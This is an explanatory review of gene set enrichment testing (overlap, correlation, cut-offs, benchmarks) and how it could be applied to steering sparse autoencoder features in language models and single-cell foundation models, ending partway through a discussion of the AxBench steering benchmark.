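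Tarca and colleagues tested PADOG on 24 datasets about diseases that have their own KEGG pathway, such as Alzheimer's disease. The matching pathway had a p-value below 0.05 in 8 datasets with PADOG, in 3 with a related method called GSA, and in none with gene set enrichment analysis. In a second run with more pathways, PADOG again found 33% of the matching pathways, but only 17% without its weights, so the weights help. But after correction for testing many pathways, PADOG found only 1 of the 24.

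Simillion and colleagues object that a gene in many pathways is likely to be a key regulator, and that its importance is a poor reason to give it less weight. The weights also do little to correct for overlap between only two sets. PADOG treats genes in more than 20 sets as if they were in 20, so a gene in two sets still has a weight above 1.9. In the example above, the 10 genes that set B shares with A would still count almost fully toward B's score.

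Removing the common genes handles that case much better, but the smaller sets that remain make the tests weaker. When Simillion and colleagues tried SetRank on 42 disease datasets, the matching set was in the final results for only 10. In at least half of the 42, the matching set had already failed the initial test, so the overlap step removed at most 11 of the 32 missing sets. Maleki and colleagues conclude that current corrections for overlap generally reduce false positives but cause the tests to miss real effects.

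### Cut-offs, set sizes and databases

An over-representation test needs a cut-off, and no natural one exists. Bora and colleagues tried gene lists of different lengths on one dataset and recommend 700 to 900 genes, or 5% to 9% of those detected. They base this on the number of significant pathways each length produced, which is weak evidence because the length that gives the most results may not give the most correct ones. Narise and colleagues used a better criterion, checking whether a test recovered the pathways that a gene was known to belong to. They compared seven cut-offs between 100 and 3,000 genes, and 500 worked best.

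Researchers also have to decide whether to test genes with increased and decreased expression together. In Bora and colleagues' dataset, a combined list gave 82% fewer significant pathways than two separate lists. Genes in a pathway mostly change in the same direction, so adding genes that changed in the other direction dilutes the result.

Bora and colleagues recommend avoiding these choices by using a method that ranks all the genes, such as gene set enrichment analysis. This removes the cut-off, but correlation between genes still affects the p-values if they come from shuffling genes. In the tomato data, a pathway's internal correlation and the strength of its p-values had a correlation of 0.775 for gene set enrichment analysis with gene shuffling, compared with 0.38 to 0.63 for the over-representation test, depending on the cut-off.

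With the wrong background, a test can select sets that reflect the tissue instead of the disease. Simillion and colleagues compared brain tumours with healthy brain tissue. When the background was every gene on the array, 4 of the top 10 sets, such as "regulation of synaptic transmission", were specific to the brain. When they left out genes that were not expressed in the samples, only 1 of the top 10 was. When they instead left out the same number of genes at random, 4 were still specific to the brain, so the improvement did not come from the smaller background.

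Sets also vary widely in size. In a collection of 3,269 curated human gene sets that Wu and Smyth examined, the median set had 35 genes and the largest had 2,282. At a correlation of 0.05, the inflation factors for those sizes would be 2.7 and 115. Even without correlation, the same average effect gives a smaller p-value in a larger set. Sorting results by p-value therefore puts large, general sets at the top, and Bora and colleagues warn that researchers can miss smaller sets with stronger effects. They suggest using the false discovery rate only to decide which sets to keep, then sorting those by enrichment score.

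The size of a set can decide the result of a self-contained test, which checks only whether any gene in the set responded. In *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis*, two self-contained methods gave significant results for every set of more than 50 randomly chosen genes in data from two types of leukaemia, probably because so many genes differ between the two.

The choice of database affects the number, size and redundancy of the gene sets. In the same benchmark, KEGG supplied 323 sets with a median of 72 genes, while Gene Ontology supplied 4,631 sets with a median of 11. Bora and colleagues advise using a large database to look for unexpected results, and accept a small one like KEGG when the researcher already has a hypothesis. But larger databases have more redundant sets, which can make the results confusing.

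Annotations also go out of date. Bora and colleagues cite a methylation array released in 2016 that used 22,588 gene names. Eight years later, 3,253 of them (14.4%) had changed. Enrichment software may fail to match an old name, and the gene then drops out of every set it belongs to. Permanent identifiers reduce this problem.

Readers often cannot check any of these choices. Bora and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 95% of articles with over-representation tests described their background inadequately, and 43% did not properly describe their correction for multiple tests. Bora and colleagues do not include correlation and overlap in their ten common mistakes, and mention them only in a short list of subtler issues near the end of their review.

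### Comparing methods without a gold standard

Biologists have no accepted gold standard experiments, where they know exactly which sets responded, so it is harder to choose a method. Maleki and colleagues describe a comparison of 13 methods whose results had little or no overlap. Most of the methods must therefore be missing real effects or reporting false ones, but the comparison can't show which results are right.

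Some researchers test the methods on simulated data, where they know the correct answer because they put it there. But Maleki and colleagues note that simulations have often used equal-sized sets with no overlap and with zero or constant correlation between genes, which leaves out much of what makes real data difficult. Others treat the results that several methods agree on as correct. *Popularity and performance of bioinformatics software* objects that agreement doesn't establish that the results are true. For example, two methods that both ignore correlation could agree on the same false positives.

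Tarca and colleagues tested methods by how highly they rank the pathway named after the disease. This avoids asking experts whether the results look plausible, which is a poor test because some published paper will support almost any result. They later enlarged their collection to 42 datasets in *A Comparison of Gene Set Analysis Methods*. Simillion and colleagues used the same benchmark but doubt that the matching set is always the most relevant one, because many disease sets include genetic markers of the disease whose expression need not change. Tarca's group developed both the benchmark and PADOG.

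The table gives some of the results that Simillion and colleagues reproduce. A rank of 0% is the top of the list, and a random ordering would give an average rank of about 50%.

| Method | Median rank of the matching set | False positives at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| PADOG | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| Over-representation test | 18.3% | 2.5% |
| Gene set enrichment analysis | 33.1% | 2.3% |
| CAMERA | 43.0% | 0.5% |

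CAMERA had the fewest false positives of the four but ranked the matching sets only slightly better than chance. SetRank had an even lower false positive rate, 0.09%, and a median rank of 0.75%, but that rank covers only the 10 datasets in which the matching set survived. Simillion and colleagues acknowledge that comparing it directly with the other ranks would be unfair.

The over-representation test does surprisingly well even though it assumes independence. *Toward a gold standard* reports a similar result on 57 datasets, using relevance scores based on known disease genes instead of one matching pathway. PADOG scored highest, but not significantly higher than the over-representation test (p = 0.85). A method can rank relevant sets near the top and still give p-values that are much too small, so a good ranking does not show how many of the sets are real.

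When researchers cause a change themselves, they come closer to knowing what a method should find. *Toward a gold standard* mentions a proposal to use bacteria and yeast in which researchers have disabled or overactivated a gene that controls other genes. The genes it controls should then respond, and a good method should find them. Steering experiments have a similar advantage because the researchers know which features they changed.

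## Applying a gene set test to steering experiments

Suppose a researcher steers with several hundred features, one at a time, and measures how much each changes some behaviour. A gene set test could then show whether a group of related features has larger effects than the rest. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a language model, but most of its parts exist in separate studies, and the methods used for genes are a guide to combining them.

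### The nearest precedents

Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, ran gene set enrichment analysis on GPT-2 small, with tokens in place of genes. For each feature, they ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly the feature directly promotes or suppresses each token as the next one. They then used a running sum to check whether tokens of one type, such as numbers or "-ing" verbs, were concentrated near the top. One feature's highest-ranked tokens suggested that it promotes pairs of capital letters, but the set analysis suggested that it promotes tokens in capitals generally.

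Bloom and Lin's token sets had some of the same faults as gene sets. One feature scored highly for both past participles and past-tense verbs, which overlap. The program that sorted tokens by part of speech counted "Viking" and "String" as "-ing" verbs. They did not calculate p-values, which they thought premature. They suggested running the same analysis on sets of features, but said the bottleneck was working out which groups of features are meaningful.

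*Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) also tests for enrichment, using the hypergeometric distribution to find features of a protein model that are active in more of the sequences with some property than chance would predict. It tests 16,384 features individually, not as sets.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) come closest to the full test. In each setup, they steered with 75 to 300 features, one at a time, and recorded the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They then checked whether the directions of a feature's neighbours predicted this strength. In the larger of two Gemma 2 models, features with more similar neighbours needed less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55. The correlation was only about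 −0.2 in Llama 3.1, and there was none in Alibaba's Qwen3 among the features that reached the target. A gene set test would be similar but use set membership as the predictor.

### From genes to features

| Gene expression study | Steering experiment |
|---|---|
| Gene | Feature |
| Difference in expression between patients and controls | Average change in the behaviour when steering with that feature alone |
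| Person | Prompt |
| Set from a pathway database | Set based on labels, decoder directions or co-activation |
| Genes the experiment could detect | Features that had a chance of being tested |
| Shuffling diagnoses | Resampling prompts |

The researcher would choose a behaviour and define the feature sets before steering. They would then steer with each feature on every prompt, score the outputs, and subtract the scores of the unsteered outputs. This gives a grid of effects with one row per feature and one column per prompt. Each row's average takes the place of a gene's difference in expression.

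Refusals need to be scored carefully, because searching for phrases such as "I cannot" can miss many of them. Khan and colleagues used this method, and in a check of 160 outputs it missed 34 of the 80 refusals. If the features in a set tend to produce politer or less direct refusals than other features do, this method would underestimate the set's effect.

The steering strength also matters, because a ranking of features made at one strength may not hold at another. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered a model with selected features at three increasing strengths while it answered multiple-choice questions. The effect grew at each step in only 51.8% of the 8,256 combinations of feature and question, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen active features. Khan and colleagues avoid picking a strength by recording the lowest one that works for each feature, but they tried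 only eight. In one setup, that strength was 2, 3 or 5 for 87 of the 88 features that reached the target, so most of the features were tied.

Compute limits how many features anyone can test. Khan and colleagues steered with each feature at eight strengths on 100 prompts, which took 800 outputs per feature. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 13 million. They first narrowed the candidates to features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then dropped those that barely changed the model's output. If members and non-members of a set do not go through the same selection, the test has the wrong background. For example, a set of refusal features would easily beat a random sample of the dictionary, because most features in the dictionary are unrelated to the prompts.

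The feature sets can come from labels. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), a language model groups features with similar meanings, based on the texts on which each feature is active and the tokens it promotes. The promoted tokens are already evidence about a feature's effect on output, so leaving them out when grouping features would be safer for this test.

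Grouping features by their observed effects makes the test circular. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered with hundreds of features individually, generating 72 outputs per feature from 12 prompts, and grouped the features by what they did, such as changing the tone or introducing a theme. These groups are useful descriptions, but a test would be certain to find that the tone features affect tone. Steering on new prompts would show only that the effects repeat, not that any other property of the features predicted them.

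Sets based on decoder directions have a milder version of this problem. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, steering with one also pushes the activations half as far along the other. Khan and colleagues think this is why features with similar neighbours need less steering strength. As evidence, they found that the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. So if one member of such a set has a strong effect, the others will probably have part of that effect too, which makes enrichment weaker evidence that the set is a meaningful group.

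### Where the parallel breaks down

Language model features have no equivalent of Gene Ontology or KEGG. Neuronpedia, a public website, provides automatically generated descriptions of many features, but their quality varies. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up the four features that ranked highest in its experiments. Three had no example texts to check a description against, and one of those three had no description either. The fourth had both, but the description did not clearly match the examples.

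Guo (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, sorted features of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 into a human-checked taxonomy and tested each category as a group. The test measured how well the groups predicted brain responses to language, not the effects of steering with them. For models trained on cell data, researchers can label features directly from pathway databases, as in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026).

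Even a good database would apply to only one dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on Llama 3 that differed only in their random starting values. When the dictionaries had about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in both. Small dictionaries are more consistent between training runs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in a second run when the dictionary had 512 features, compared with 54.5% when it had 32,768.

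A set of features might be reproducible when an SAE is retrained, even if its individual features change. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing when another SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Features in the smaller group often responded to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them barely changed the model's predictions. These features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time.

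This is encouraging for feature sets, but the region was large, with an effective dimension about 60% of that of the whole space. A set of 25 features about one concept may not be as reproducible. A researcher could check by using the same rule to choose features from a second dictionary and repeating the test. The steering experiments need repeating too. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), the measured effect of a feature for the token "al" was about seven times as large with one type of SAE as with another.

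Steering researchers have a large advantage over geneticists because they can directly change what they study. Mootha and colleagues could not change the expression of 106 genes in the men they studied, so a difference between the groups might have been a cause of diabetes or a result of it. Steering researchers can change a single feature or every feature in a set at once, and running the same prompt without steering gives them a nearly perfect control.

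### Enrichment and joint steering

Enrichment means that the members of a set tend to have larger effects than other features when researchers steer with them one at a time. The usual claim for joint steering is that changing all the members together works better than changing the best single feature. A set can be enriched even if joint steering has no such advantage.

If ten features have almost the same direction and all increase refusals, the set is strongly enriched, but adding all ten, each at a tenth of the strength, gives almost the same vector as adding one at full strength. Members can also interfere with each other when changed together. Even if a set's average member does better than most features, one member may do better than the whole set, just as one gene predicted the diabetic men's aerobic capacity better than its pathway did.

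If several features can substitute for each other, suppressing all of them may have a large effect even though suppressing any one of them does nothing. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a set of three features that seems to work this way. An enrichment test on single-feature effects would miss their joint effect.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A researcher has 25 features whose labels mention formal writing, and steers with each of them and with several thousand others. A judge rates how formal the outputs are. On average, the 25 members raise the rating by 0.25 points more than the other features do, and the effects of individual features have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the effects are independent, the standard error of the members' average is 0.5/√25 = 0.1. The other features are so numerous that we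 can ignore the uncertainty in their average, so

z = 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5

and the two-sided p-value is 0.012. This looks like good evidence of enrichment.

Now suppose the effects of two members have an average correlation of 0.1. The variance inflation factor from the gene tests is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the standard error is √3.4, or about 1.84, times as large:

z = 2.5 / 1.84 ≈ 1.36

The p-value is now about 0.17, so the evidence is weak. With a correlation of 0.01, the default in Wu and Smyth's software, z would be 2.2 and the result would still be significant at the 5% level.

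Some correlation is likely because the researcher tests all the features on the same prompts. A prompt that is hard to make more formal will reduce the effects of members and non-members alike, so its influence largely cancels out. The correlation that matters is any additional correlation among the members. For example, features with similar directions will tend to succeed on the same prompts.

We can account for this correlation without guessing its size. For each prompt, we subtract the average effect of the other features from the average effect of the 25 members, then use an ordinary test of whether these differences average more than zero. If the members succeed and fail together, the differences will vary more from prompt to prompt, and the test takes that variation into account. This test is the equivalent of the sample shuffling that Gatti and colleagues recommend for genes, and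 its p-value applies to new prompts of the same kind.

The number of prompts then limits how strong the evidence can be, however many features the researcher tests. One way to get a p-value is to flip the signs of the differences at random, since positive and negative differences should be equally likely if membership has no effect. Six prompts allow only 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs, so the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/64, or about 0.03. Twelve prompts allow 4,096 combinations, which lowers the minimum to about 0.0005.

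### How hard a set pushes

Joint steering needs a separate correction, because several directions added together also push harder than one. Suppose a set has m decoder directions, each of length one, with an average cosine similarity of ρ between pairs. When we add them, the squared length of the result is the sum of all their dot products. Each direction's product with itself is 1, and the other m(m − 1) products average ρ, so

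|d₁ + … + dₘ|² = m + m(m − 1)ρ = m(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The bracketed expression has the same form as the variance inflation factor, because both calculations add up terms for every pair. Here ρ is the similarity between directions, whereas in the enrichment test it was the correlation between effects. A researcher can calculate the similarity from the dictionary alone.

If 25 unit-length feature vectors have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.1, their sum has a squared length of 25 × (1 + 24 × 0.1) = 85 and a length of about 9.2. Adding every feature in the set at the strength normally used for one therefore produces a steering vector about 9.2 times as long as that for a single feature.

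The formula fits the three features that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with together. The features' pairwise cosine similarities were −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, which average 0.11, so the predicted combined length is √(3 × 1.22), or 1.91, the value they report. To allow for this extra length, they compared the set at a strength of 500 with a single feature at 1,000, since 500 × 1.91 is about 955. In one test, this reduced the set's advantage from 89 percentage points to 33.

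Dividing the strength by the length of the sum makes the single-feature and set pushes equal in size, but they still move the activations by different amounts along each feature's direction. In the 25-feature example, steering with one feature at strength 1 moves the activations by 1 along its own direction and by an average of 0.1 along each of the others. Steering with the matched set moves them by an average of 9.2/25, or 0.37, along each member's direction. The set should therefore do better than the single feature if the behaviour depends on many of the members, and worse if it depends mostly on one.

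### Five checks for a feature set

A claim that a set steers better than a single feature is more convincing if it survives these checks.

1. **Matched perturbation size.** Matching the lengths is a reasonable start, but two vectors of equal length can do different amounts of damage, so the researchers should also compare how fluent and accurate the outputs remain. It is better still to test both over a range of strengths and compare the best result for each.

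2. **Matched control sets.** A control set should have as many features as the tested set. They should also be about as active, because features that are rarely active may have little effect. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, did this in a study of activations, comparing three medical features per layer with 30 random features matched on how strongly they were active. For joint steering, the control directions should also add up to the same length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's five control sets did so to within 0.03.

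3. **Correlated members.** The margin of error should reflect the number of prompts, not the number of features or outputs. Resampling assumes that the units are independent, as *Integrative set enrichment testing for multiple omics platforms* notes for people in gene studies, and 12 answers to one prompt are not. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a rate of 87.5% in 96 outputs from eight prompts. The 95% interval was 79% to 93% when they treated the outputs as independent, and 77% to 97% when they resampled prompts. Several rewordings of one prompt should also count as one.

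4. **Overlap with other behaviours.** Features for refusal may also affect formality or willingness to give medical advice, and a larger set has more chances to include such features. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so the features that increased refusals most cheaply may also have changed other things. Researchers can score several behaviours besides the target, then remove the features that the set shares with another set and steer again. If the effect disappears, it came from the shared features.

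5. **Sensitivity to the boundary.** The result should not depend on exactly which features are in the set. Fraile Navarro and colleagues repeated their comparison with 3, 5, 10 and 20 medical features. Rankings are an unreliable way to draw the boundary, since Liu and colleagues found in several tasks that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best ones for steering. Researchers can vary the cut-off and leave out one member at a time. If leaving out one feature removes most of the effect, they may not need the set.

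## Cell models whose features are labelled with pathway databases

Single-cell foundation models are AI models trained on gene expression. Such a model takes the activity of thousands of genes in one cell, with each gene treated roughly like a word, and learns to predict some genes from the others. Sparse autoencoders work on these models much as they do on language models, but the features respond to genes, so biologists can label them using Gene Ontology or KEGG and check the labels against experiments on real cells. Kendiukhov, who has published several such studies, argues in the blog post *sparse autoencoders for single cell models* that biology provides the ground truth that language lacks.

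### From genes to labels

Kendiukhov's *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* is an atlas of the features in two of these models, Geneformer and scGPT. Kendiukhov trained a separate SAE on each of Geneformer's 18 layers and scGPT's 12, which gave 82,525 live features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. To label each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active on average and tested them for over-representation in five databases. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one gene set.

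The number 20 is arbitrary, since a feature may respond to two genes or two hundred. Yanovsky (2026), in *Dissecting AIDO.Cell*, the journal of a thesis project on a third model, avoids a fixed number by calculating a participation ratio for each feature:

PR = (Σ Fⱼ²)² / Σ Fⱼ⁴

Here Fⱼ is the feature's average activation on gene j. A feature equally active on n genes and inactive on the rest has a ratio of n. One with activations of 2, 1 and 1 has a ratio of 36/18 = 2, so only its top two genes enter the test. The median was about 25 genes.

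*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports significant Gene Ontology labels for about 64% of SAE features, compared with 34% for the model's raw activations. But *SAEs on AIDO.Cell*, a 2026 post, reports that independent component analysis, a much older way to split activations into directions, gave labels almost exactly as specific as the SAE's.

Schuster (2025), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, introduced a tool called scFeatureLens that starts from cells instead:

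1. Take the 1% of cells in which the feature is most active, and up to 1,000 cells in which it is inactive.
2. Compare the gene expression that the model predicts for the two groups, and list the genes that differ.
3. Test which Gene Ontology terms are over-represented in the list, and keep those with a p-value below 0.01.

| Study | Model | Genes used for the label | Features labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
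| Kendiukhov | Geneformer | Top 20 by activation | 52% |
| Kendiukhov | scGPT | Top 20 by activation | 31% |
| Yanovsky | AIDO.Cell | Varies, median about 25 | 64% |
| Schuster | multiDGD | Genes that differ between high and inactive cells | 82% |
| Schuster | Geneformer | Genes that differ between high and inactive cells | 75% |

Geneformer appears twice, with 52% and 75%. The two studies used different cells, SAEs, significance thresholds and gene lists, so the percentages are little help in judging which features are easier to interpret. Labels from scFeatureLens can also be very imprecise. Features of multiDGD had an average of 95.5 terms each, and the most common terms, broad ones about immune response and signalling, applied to more than 2,500 of its 5,318 features.

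All these methods find genes that correlate with a feature's activity, which may not be the genes that cause it. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, took cells in which a feature was active and replaced one gene's expression at a time with its value in a similar cell where the feature was inactive. They ranked the genes by how much each replacement reduced the feature's activation, then ran gene set enrichment analysis on the whole ranking. Genes near the top of this ranking affected the feature more than genes chosen by comparing expression. Nearly half of the features still had no interpretation.

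### Modules of hundreds of features

To group features, Kendiukhov measured how much more often two of them were active together than chance would predict:

PMI(i, j) = log₂ [ P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j)) ]

If two features are each active 1% of the time, they should coincide 0.01% of the time by chance. If they coincide 0.08% of the time, their score is log₂ 8, or 3. Kendiukhov linked the pairs with significantly high scores and ran a community detection algorithm, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.

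This gave 141 modules across all layers of Geneformer and 76 across those of scGPT, with 5 to 12 in each layer. Geneformer's first layer has six, averaging about 760 features each, with themes such as cell cycle, metabolism and immune signalling. The modules cover at least 96% of the live features in every Geneformer layer, so membership is weak evidence of anything, and the atlas notes that sharing a module may be "nearly unavoidable". Members of a module also have decoder directions barely more alike than those of non-members, so grouping features by co-activation can produce very different sets from grouping them by direction.

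In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) checked whether co-activation matches causal influence. Ablating features in three Geneformer layers changed many features in later layers. Of the changed features, 90.6%, 94.8% and 91.7% were also on lists of features that co-activate across the same layers. Kendiukhov concludes that each method validates the other, but the lists contained about 90%, 95% and 92% of all live features in the later layers, so live features picked at random would have matched about as well.

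Kendiukhov did not steer with the modules. The closest experiment is in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), where Kendiukhov ablated three Geneformer features at once, one from each of three layers. For seven triplets with the same or related pathway labels, the joint effect averaged 59% of the sum of the three separate effects, or about 1.8 times the effect of an average member. For one triplet that mixed DNA repair with cell division, it was 56% of the sum. These results give no sign that a shared pathway label matters, though only one mixed triplet was available for comparison.

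### Tests against real gene knockdowns

CRISPRi is a technique for turning down a chosen gene in living cells. For the atlas, Kendiukhov used a published CRISPRi experiment in which researchers had turned down more than 2,000 genes, one per cell, and ran cells for 100 of these genes through Geneformer. Of these 100 genes, 48 code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If Geneformer had learned which genes a factor controls, turning the factor down should change features whose top genes are its known targets.

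For 92 of the 100 genes, the knockdown changed at least one of Geneformer's features. But the features that changed matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. When Kendiukhov trained another SAE on cells from more tissues, the number rose to 5. None of those five was among the original three, which suggests that many of the matches are due to chance. The database of known targets is incomplete, so the test may also miss some real matches.

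The circuit study's results were little better when Kendiukhov used links between features to predict how turning down one gene would affect another. The predicted direction was right for 56.4% of 282,250 gene pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and the predicted and actual effect sizes had a correlation of 0.038. For 36 of 599 genes, the predicted targets included significantly more responding genes than expected at the 5% level, but about 30 genes would pass that test by chance.

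In *Probing regulatory logic* (2026), Yanovsky ran a different test on AIDO.Cell, using TBX21, a transcription factor in T cells. If the model had learned that TBX21 regulates its targets, steering a feature at TBX21's position in the input should affect the targets more than steering at a target's position affects TBX21. The effects were about equal in both directions, as we would expect if the model had learned only that these genes occur together. The test covered one factor and three targets.

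*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) attributes such models' failure to predict the effects of changing a gene more to the training objective than to model size. The knockdown tests compare the models with real cells, so a feature could fail these tests and still give good control over the model's own output.

### Steering T cells with 51 features

Yanovsky steered AIDO.Cell by multiplying a feature's activation by a chosen factor. *Steering single features* (2026) describes two examples. Doubling a feature labelled "B-cell identity" raised the expression of genes for B-cell signalling, and multiplying it by −2 lowered it. Multiplying a "viral defence" feature by 5 lowered the expression of antiviral genes, and multiplying it by −5 raised it. This second label matched the genes that changed, but their expression moved in the opposite direction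 from what the label suggested.

Cell identity depends on many groups of genes, so Yanovsky next looked for a set of features that would make CD4 T cells, which mostly help other immune cells, resemble CD8 T cells, which kill infected ones. Yanovsky optimised the multipliers of all the features to bring the CD4 cells' activations closer to the CD8 average, with a penalty that kept most features near their normal values. *Steering cell identity* (2026) reports that 51 features ended up with multipliers more than 0.3 from normal. Their labels included CD8 T-cell activation and cell killing, as well as generic processes such as RNA processing.

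Of the 1,144 CD4 cells, 81% moved closer to the CD8 average, most of them only slightly. Among the genes more active in CD8 cells, 70% changed in the right direction, but most of these differ little between the two cell types. The genes for the CD8 protein itself, CD8A and CD8B, hardly changed.

Yanovsky then repeated the search, optimising the model's predicted gene expression instead. *Latent vs. expression objective* (2026) reports that this closed much more of the gap for the most important genes, but moved 83% of cells further from the CD8 average in activation space. It also needed more features, 77 compared with 16, counting only those with multipliers more than 0.5 away from normal. A set of features may therefore bring activations closer to the target but have little effect on the model's output, or the reverse.

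The experiment steers with a set of features, but it gives no evidence that the set works better than a single feature. Yanovsky reports no results for the best single feature or for 51 features chosen without regard to T cells. The 81% figure also measures the distance that the procedure was minimising.

### Do labelled features steer better?

The atlas includes an ablation test on 50 well-labelled Geneformer features. For the median feature, ablation changed the model's output 2.36 times as much on genes that matched the label as on other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, perhaps because the original expression values were missing and Kendiukhov had to give every gene the same value.

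Part of Geneformer's 2.36 probably comes from the design of the test. A feature's label comes from the genes where it is most active, and ablating the feature has no direct effect on genes where it is inactive. The test also leaves out unlabelled features, so it cannot show whether a label makes a feature more useful.

The exhaustive study did include unlabelled features. Kendiukhov ablated 4,065 features in one Geneformer layer, one at a time, and counted how many later features each one affected. Of the 20 with the widest influence, 8 (40%) had no label, compared with 46% of all 4,065. So whether a feature has a label is almost no guide to its influence. These figures lean slightly against the claim in Kendiukhov's blog post that the most important features disproportionately lack labels.

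In the same study, Kendiukhov took 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells and amplified them in immature cells. Only five of them moved the model's output towards maturity on average, including all three from the last layer. At five times normal activation, the seven features with labels shifted the output by an average of 0.0014 in either direction, on a scale based on cosine similarity, and the seven without labels shifted it by 0.0013. This is the most direct comparison available, and the labels made no visible difference, but 14 features are too few to settle the question.

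### The circularity objection

Suppose we pick a gene for part of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, and list the 19 genes whose expression correlates most strongly with its own. Many of them will probably be ribosome genes too, so an over-representation test will label the list "translation" with a tiny p-value, even though we used no AI model.

A single-cell model learns to predict genes from other genes, so it has to learn which ones vary together. Gatti and colleagues found that genes in the same pathway tend to vary together, and Kendiukhov writes in the circuit study that SAE features are "defined by co-expression". If the features and the databases both group genes this way, many features will match a pathway even if the model has learned nothing else about biology. The usual tests make matches even easier to find because they treat genes as independent. The same mistake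 put photosynthesis near the top of so many lists in the tomato data.

Some of the evidence that features form meaningful groups has a similar flaw. *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* links features that share top genes and reports that the Gene Ontology labels of linked features overlap far more than those of other pairs (0.247 on average, against 0.018). The labels come from those same genes, so linked features would almost inevitably have more similar labels.

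A better test would compare the features with groups of genes from the raw expression data, matched in size and co-expression, to see which correspond to pathways more often. The atlas doesn't include this comparison. It is not encouraging that independent component analysis, a simpler method, found equally specific labels in the same activations.

The labels can still be correct despite this objection. Expression levels of B-cell genes do rise and fall together, and a feature that tracks them may be enough for someone who wants to turn them all up. But a feature's match with its label isn't evidence that the model has learned what controls those genes.

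### What carries over to language models

Labels for language model features also describe what activates a feature, so they can miss some of its effects. Anthropic found in 2024 that features apparently related to gender bias could also affect age bias. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that no earlier method was known for predicting, without steering, which features will steer stably and with few side effects. A curated database of language concepts, similar to the Gene Ontology, could make labels more consistent, but the cell studies suggest that researchers would still have to steer with a feature to learn the direction of its effect.

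The failed knockdown tests are less relevant to language models. Predictions about cells are useful only if real cells behave the same way, but in language model steering researchers usually want to change the text itself, so a model that had learned only which words go together might still be easy to steer. The conflict between AIDO.Cell's two objectives is a more useful warning. Researchers often choose language model features by comparing activations too, and a set of features that brings the activations closer to a target may not bring the text closer.

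## Steering with one well-chosen feature: AxBench and the Eiffel Tower model

A feature set can look better than a single feature just because researchers compared it with a poorly chosen one. In the first large benchmark of steering methods, single features from sparse autoencoders did very badly. Researchers have since got much better results on the same benchmark by choosing features differently, still using one at a time. In another experiment, adding seven more features to a good one barely helped. These results are the best evidence that the choice of feature matters more than the number of features, although each comparison has a weakness that may make single features look better than they are.

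### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. They tested two layers in each of two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features on Neuronpedia, so each concept came with a feature that was supposed to represent it.

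The benchmark has two tasks. In the detection task, a method must distinguish texts that contain the concept from texts that do not, some of which use a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, the model answers ordinary instructions, and the method must work the concept into the answers. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, picked the one that did best on five instructions, and reported the results on five others.

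A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), how well it related to the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. An answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2.

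The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: a written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA: fine-tuning a small number of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
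| ReFT-r1: one direction trained on examples | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |

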